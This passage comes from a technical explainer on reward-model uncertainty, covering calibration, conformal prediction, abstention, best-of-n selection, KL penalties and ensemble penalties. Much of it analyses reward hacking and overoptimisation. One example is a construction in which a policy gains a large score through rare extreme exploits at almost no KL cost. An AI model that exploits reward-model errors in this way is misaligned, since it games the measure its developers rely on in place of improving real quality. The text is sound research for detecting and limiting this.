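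The preference probability can be checked directly on held-out comparisons, with pairs grouped as they are for expected calibration error. If the predictions differ from the observed preference rates, a monotone curve fitted to the observed rates can replace the logistic function, removing both the logistic and Gaussian assumptions. In a group with a 90% agreement rate, about 1,000 pairs give a standard error of one percentage point. As *RewardUQ* explains, each pair has to be included in both orders. Datasets usually list the chosen response first, so the observed preference rate would otherwise be 100% in every group.

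The probability that A's true score is higher cannot be checked this way, because true scores cannot be observed. Held-out pairs record only annotators' choices, so they cannot show directly whether A's true score is higher in 84% of the cases where a method assigns a probability of 84%.

Calibration is also averaged over pairs, so a model may be overconfident about code and underconfident about chat yet look calibrated overall. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) separate weaker and stronger forms of calibration for this reason in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They prove that calibration on full rankings implies calibration on pairs but not the reverse, so a reward model with accurate pairwise probabilities can still give wrong probabilities for the order of three responses. In their tests of RLHF reward models, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy.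 A good leaderboard score is therefore some evidence that a model's probabilities are trustworthy, but it doesn't replace checking calibration on the developer's own pairs.

### Conformal sets for a pair

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to give a guarantee for a model's predictions without assuming a distribution for its errors. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Bradley-Terry comparisons, with margins computed from the implicit rewards of a policy trained with DPO. The procedure needs only predicted preference probabilities, so it could also use an ordinary reward model.

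For each pair in a calibration set, the method computes −log of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If there are 999 pairs and the developer accepts a miss rate of γ = 20%, the threshold is the 800th smallest value, since 1,000 × 0.8 = 800. If that value is 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40, the prediction set for a new pair contains every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.40. A pair predicted at 70% gets a set containing only the more likely outcome, and a pair predicted at 55% gets both. If the model is accurate enough that the probability cutoff exceeds 0.5, some pairs get an empty set.

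The set contains the annotator's choice at least 80% of the time if the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. This guarantee doesn't require Gaussian uncertainty or a correct Bradley-Terry model.

The guarantee applies to all sets together, so a single predicted winner can be wrong more often than the overall miss rate. Sets with both outcomes are always right, so all the misses fall on the other sets. If half the sets contain both outcomes, half contain one, and the overall miss rate is 20%, then 40% of the single predictions are wrong.

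Liu, Xu and colleagues also convert these sets into bounds on the true margin. Since the sets miss at most a share γ of choices on average, the chance of a miss can exceed γ/α for at most a share α of pairs. For the remaining pairs, a set containing only A means that an annotator picks B with probability at most γ/α. Under Bradley-Terry, this requires

margin ≥ log((α − γ)/γ)

With γ = 1% and α = 10%, a set of outcomes containing only A implies a margin of at least 2.2, and the method's sets of plausible margins include the true one at least 90% of the time. But the sets of outcomes must cover 99% of choices, so where annotators often disagree, most of them contain both outcomes and place no limit on the margin. The values in the paper's ranking experiments, γ = 20% and α = 30%, would be of little use for pairs, because the lower bound becomes −0.69, which doesn't establish that A is better.

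This second step does depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the true preference rates differ from the formula by an average of Δ, the allowed share of misses rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). With α = 10% and γ = 1%, an average difference of one percentage point doubles the allowed share to 20%.

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses conformal prediction differently, to measure how reliable each answer is and weight the training loss by that reliability. This is not the same as measuring how reliable the comparison is, for the same reason that two wide intervals don't imply an uncertain margin.

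### When to abstain or ask for another label

Whether to abstain depends on how heavily a mistake is penalized. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives the rule that a language model should answer a question when its calibrated confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and abstaining earns 0, then answering with confidence p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds this threshold. The same calculation applies to comparing two responses.

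For λ = 4, the threshold is 80%. In the original example, the confidence that A has the higher true score is 84%, so a developer who wants the response with the higher true score should choose A. The confidence that the next annotator will prefer A is only 70%, so a developer whose choice counts as wrong whenever that annotator disagrees should abstain.

A threshold can also be computed from data. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes an abstention threshold from a whole set of answers at a chosen risk tolerance, and takes that threshold into account when training the model's confidence. It also rewards fine-grained confidence values during training, because models otherwise tend to give a few coarse ones. A five-member ensemble that counts votes is similarly coarse, since its confidence can take only six values.

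For pairs, the developer can sort held-out comparisons by confidence, lower the threshold until the error rate among accepted pairs reaches the tolerance, and then confirm that rate on new pairs. Confirming an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 accepted pairs, even if the model ranks them all correctly. Annotator disagreement limits how low the error rate can go, even when the developer knows the reward margin exactly. Under Bradley-Terry, the margin must exceed 2.9 for fewer than 5% of annotators to prefer the lower-scoring response.

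*CAMEL* (2026) uses a language model to judge pairs of responses and triggers further reflection only when the model's confidence is low. It measures confidence as the absolute log ratio of the probabilities of the two verdicts, which is equivalent to the size of a Bradley-Terry margin. On its training examples, correct verdicts were concentrated at large margins and errors at small ones. This supports spending extra effort on close pairs, but some of those errors are unavoidable, because even a perfect model disagrees with 48% of labels when the true margin is 0.1.

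A small margin alone therefore doesn't show whether another label would help. The table compares three pairs that have the same probability that A's true score is higher. The last column uses the Laplace approximation, under the assumption that the estimated margin stays the same after ten more judgements of the pair.

| Margin | Standard deviation | A's true score is higher | Annotator prefers A | Standard deviation after ten more judgements |
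|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

More labels for the first pair would be wasted because annotators are nearly indifferent, the model already predicts this, and either response will do. For the third pair, ten judgements cut the standard deviation by more than half and would probably settle the ranking. To choose among many pairs, Liusie and colleagues use the product of p(1−p) and the margin's variance, which ranks these pairs in the same order.

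One extra label often can't change which response the developer picks. In the second pair, another vote for A would raise the average margin from 1 to about 1.26, and a vote for B would lower it to about 0.41, so A would stay ahead either way. If the margin stayed at 1, the developer would need about nine more judgements to be 95% certain that A's true score is higher. If the judges consistently disagree with each other, these judgements will narrow the uncertainty about the average preference, but the developer will still have to decide whose preference to follow.

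## Choosing the best of many responses and training against the score

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favor responses with unusually high scores, and a Gaussian that fits typical scores well can be badly wrong in that range. Whether the high-scoring responses are good depends mainly on how heavy-tailed the reward model's errors are and whether those errors are independent of quality, neither of which a histogram of scores shows directly.

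The two distributions that matter at first are the distribution of scores over responses to a single prompt and the distribution of errors over the same responses. A response's error is its score minus its true value, which is how much it has of the quality the developer wants, measured on the same scale as the score.

### The highest of n scores

The table gives the average highest score among n sampled responses, in standard deviations above the mean. The left-skewed distribution is a flipped gamma with a skewness of −1. The last column gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling.

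| n | Normal | Logistic | Left-skewed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.61 | 1.57 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 3.37 | 1.72 | 4.55 |

The expected best score is nearly the same for normal and logistic distributions with 16 samples, but differs by more than half a standard deviation with 256. It rises much less with extra samples when scores are left-skewed, the most common departure from normality in published histograms. For these scores, going from 16 to 256 samples adds 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.06 for a normal distribution.

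*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) estimates these averages without assuming a shape for the reward distribution. It scores one large sample of N responses and averages the result of best-of-n over every subset of size n. If the scores are in increasing order, the i-th score is the highest in a share C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is reliable when N is several times larger than n.

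The KL column comes from the formula log n − (n−1)/n. Let u be the share of the language model's responses that score below a given response, and suppose there are no ties. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1), since any of the n samples could be the pick and the other n−1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the picked responses, which is log n + (n−1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. With ties or repeated responses, it gives an upper bound.

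The shape of the reward distribution determines how far the average score can rise at a given KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation s, no policy at KL divergence K can raise the average by more than s√(2K). For best-of-256, this limit is 3.02 standard deviations. Selection raises the average by 2.83 standard deviations if scores are normal and by 3.37 if they are logistic, so the Gaussian limit would understate how far selection can raise logistic scores.

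### How much of a high score is real

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose true value and error are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variances v and e. The score then has variance v + e, and its covariance with true value is v. Now consider the remainder

true value − (v / (v + e)) × score

Its covariance with the score is v − v = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Therefore

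average true value at a given score = (v / (v + e)) × score

The slope is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error's distribution has any shape, as long as the error stays within a very narrow range.

If v and e are both 1, a high-scoring response's true value is, on average, half its score. Best-of-16 selects responses with an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 1.25. Best-of-256 raises these averages to 4.0 and 2.0. The gap between score and true value grows with more selection, but the average true value always rises too.

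That last conclusion depends on the tail of the error. The next table shows average true values for three error distributions, each with variance 1. True value is still Gaussian with variance 1, and the Student t distribution has five degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal error | Logistic error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.81 | 1.12 |
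| 8 | 4.00 | 1.81 | 0.80 |

The shape of the error barely matters at a score of 2, but a response that scores 8 may be excellent or only a little better than average, depending on that shape. With Student t error, an extreme score most likely comes from one extreme error, so extreme scores become less informative about quality as they rise. With logistic error, the average true value levels off as the score rises. The logistic distribution has an exponential tail, so each extra point of true value makes the error needed to reach the score more likely by the same factor, however high the score. The mix of true values therefore stops changing. The ceiling on the average is the variance of true value divided by the scale of the logistic distribution, 1/0.55 = 1.81.

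### What a KL penalty can prevent

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail decays more slowly than any exponential. To illustrate their construction, suppose the reference model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, which gives them a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. A new policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, without changing the relative frequencies of scores above that threshold or of those below it. Scores above 10,000 average 15,000, so the policy's average score rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only 0.02. If the scores were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

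A higher threshold gives the same gain with a smaller KL divergence. Making one response in 100,000 score above a million also adds about 15 points to the average score, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. By the same method, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. This result doesn't require error and true value to be independent.

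The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together when β is fixed. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to reach a target. Under such training, a policy that already exploits the reward model can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out the construction, but it also removes the incentive to pursue very large real gains.

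The light-tailed case is better, and the reason is simple. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by

exp(score/β) = exp(true value/β) × exp(error/β)

If error and true value are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true values. A weaker penalty therefore raises true value as it would with a perfect reward model. When true value is Gaussian with variance v, its average rises by v/β. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided true value has no upper bound.

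This argument does not require Gaussian error. It also holds if the errors are spread evenly between −3 and 3, or if their distribution has two peaks. A normality test is therefore the wrong check for a developer who relies on a KL penalty, because it can reject harmless distributions and fail to detect a dangerous tail.

Exponential tails are a borderline case. Logistic error is light-tailed under Kwa and colleagues' definition, but with a scale of 0.55, the average of exp(error/β) becomes infinite once β falls to 0.55. Below that, the penalised objective has no maximum, because extreme scores add more to it than the penalty subtracts. While β is above 0.55, true value can rise by at most 1.81, the same ceiling as in the table. A second theorem in the same paper, about keeping only responses above a score threshold, avoids the problem by requiring tails thinner than any exponential.

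### When errors depend on quality

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Gao and colleagues tested what happens to true value under strong optimisation, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

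The large model's score first rose and then fell. The best-of-n results followed d(a − b·d) and the reinforcement learning results followed d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve, chosen using results up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under the Gaussian formula, true value could never fall as the score rises, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong.

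Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the small reward model scored at 0.23 and the large one at 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the large one at −0.34. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the decline on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model would keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helped.

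Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested, so they also suspect that the decline comes from errors that depend on quality. In their example, an apparently harmless dependence is enough to stop progress. True value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every true value, and neither true value nor error is heavy-tailed. But the highest scores come almost entirely from the group with errors, whose true values can't exceed 1. As the score increases, the average true value approaches 1, because responses with higher true values need smaller errors to reach a high score. The paper gives this limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.

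Dependence can do harm even when everything is jointly Gaussian. If c is the covariance between error and true value, the slope in the selection formula becomes

(v + c) / (v + e + 2c)

With v = 1, e = 4 and a correlation of −0.6, the covariance is −1.2 and the slope is −0.08. Selecting for high scores then lowers quality slightly, even though the histogram of scores is Gaussian. A reward model this bad would rank ordinary responses worse than chance, so a developer would probably notice. It is harder to detect in advance that quality will rise and then fall, because this happens only if the relationship between error and quality changes as the score increases.

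Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not fix this. The large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

The useful amount of optimisation also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues study this in a model where the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

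gain in true reward ≤ s√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. The best a policy can do is pick the highest of those. Real reward models generalise to responses outside their training data, which this model doesn't allow, so the formula is more useful for its rate of growth than for its exact value. It implies that ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of about 2.3 in the KL budget, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

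They tested the growth rate using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each for best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward it reached. For the smallest model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% when √M replaced √(log M) and 57.1% when M did.

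Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward resembles choosing among independent Gaussian variables. A stricter test compares √(log M) with log M, because the highest of M Gaussian variables grows like √(log M) and the highest of M logistic variables grows like log M. For the smallest model, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. For the two larger models, √(log M) fit better when the labels had no noise. The two curves are hard to distinguish over this range of M, because when scaled to match at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but only modest evidence for a Gaussian tail.

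### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

One precaution against erroneously high scores is to lower a response's score when that score is uncertain. The relevant distribution here describes epistemic uncertainty about a single response's score, with mean μ and standard deviation s.

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty by imagining an adversary who replaces the developer's distribution p for the reward r with a more pessimistic distribution q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The adversary therefore minimises

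average of r under q + β × KL(q, p)

The solution multiplies p by exp(−r/β) and rescales it to a total of 1, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives the adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) under p)

For a Gaussian, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)), so the adjusted reward is exactly μ − s²/(2β). For other shapes, this is only the start of a series:

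μ − s²/(2β) + skewness × s³/(6β²) − excess kurtosis × s⁴/(24β³) + …

Negative skewness and heavy tails lower the adjusted reward further. The table shows its value when μ = 2 and s = 1. The skewed distributions are gammas with a skewness of 1 or −1.

| Shape of the uncertainty | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Right-skewed | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.39 |
| Logistic | 1.74 | 1.44 | −∞ |
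| Left-skewed | 1.70 | 1.23 | −∞ |
| Student t | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

When β is twice the standard deviation, the Gaussian formula works well for every shape except the Student t. When β is half the standard deviation, three of the five shapes give minus infinity, so the rule would reject the response however high its mean. The formula makes sense only if the average of exp(−r/β) is finite, and with a heavy left tail it is infinite at every β. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues suggest a penalty based on quantiles instead.

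The derivation also makes two choices that a developer might not want. First, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the β of the KL penalty for simplicity. If the two differ, the size of the uncertainty penalty is again a setting to tune. Second, they assume an adversary. They show that a Bayesian argument without one gives μ + s²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the penalty depends on an assumption about how optimisation exploits errors and does not follow from uncertainty alone.

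With an ensemble, the developer can average exp(−r/β) over the members directly. A large β then gives nearly the average score, and a small β gives nearly the lowest. The Gaussian formula can fall well below the lowest score. Suppose eight members score a response at 2, two score it at −2, and β = 0.25. The direct calculation gives −1.6, while the Gaussian formula gives −4.5. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a few members are too few to estimate skewness and kurtosis reliably.

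### Do the penalties work?

Liu, Lu and Sun apply a similar idea to best-of-n. Their rule picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a multiple of its standard deviation. They prove that, under the assumptions behind their confidence intervals, the average shortfall from the best available response shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound on this shortfall is smaller when the comparisons cover responses similar to the best ones, and doesn't require good coverage of bad responses.

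They tested the rule on 805 prompts with up to 128 responses each, using the reward model they had trained on PRISM ratings. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen responses.

| Responses per prompt | Highest score | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better at every size, but by at most about 2%, and the results have no error bars. Liu, Lu and Sun also added the lower bound to three other versions of best-of-n, where it helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. The lower bound did not prevent overoptimisation. Both columns peak at 40 responses, and the lower bound's picks from 128 responses were worse than the ordinary rule's picks from 20.

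Part of the weakness may come from penalising the standard deviation of a single score, which includes uncertainty about the prompt's offset. Suppose two responses have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, and uncertainty about the offset adds a variance of 4 to each. The standard deviations become 2.01 and 2.24, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.23 and the penalty barely distinguishes the two responses. Penalising the variance would preserve the full difference in variance, and removing the offset first would also avoid the problem.

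Errors that all the plausible reward models share are a more basic obstacle. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits an ensemble's error into a part that all members share and a part specific to each member. Averaging the members' scores reduces only the specific part, and disagreement between members measures only that part too. The scores alone cannot reveal the shared part, because adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting it requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble.

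Light-tailed errors also limit how much selection exaggerates quality. Apart from any constant offset, the picked response's average score exceeds its true value by at most √(2w log n), where w is the variance of the ensemble's average error (or a slightly larger number if the errors aren't Gaussian). Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared. For best-of-256, the bound is 3.33 with one reward model, 2.58 with five and 2.35 with infinitely many. The first few members therefore provide most of the possible benefit, and no penalty on disagreement can remove the remaining exaggeration, because it comes from error that all members share.

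Experiments with penalties have had mixed results. Hahami and colleagues cite Coste and others (2024), who found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking, and PURM's policy also improved with a penalty on overlap. But Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. In Afrin and Shihab's own tests with real models, disagreement became a less useful warning as the search for high scores intensified.

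A developer can check for overoptimisation by asking people to compare the highest-scoring of n responses with a randomly chosen one, at several values of n, such as 16, 64 and 256. If the win rate stops rising while the score keeps going up, the extra score is coming from the reward model's errors. Distinguishing a 70% win rate from a 75% one by two standard errors requires about 640 judgements at each value of n. The same check works for reinforcement learning, using saved versions of the policy at increasing KL divergences, and it doesn't assume any distribution has a particular shape.
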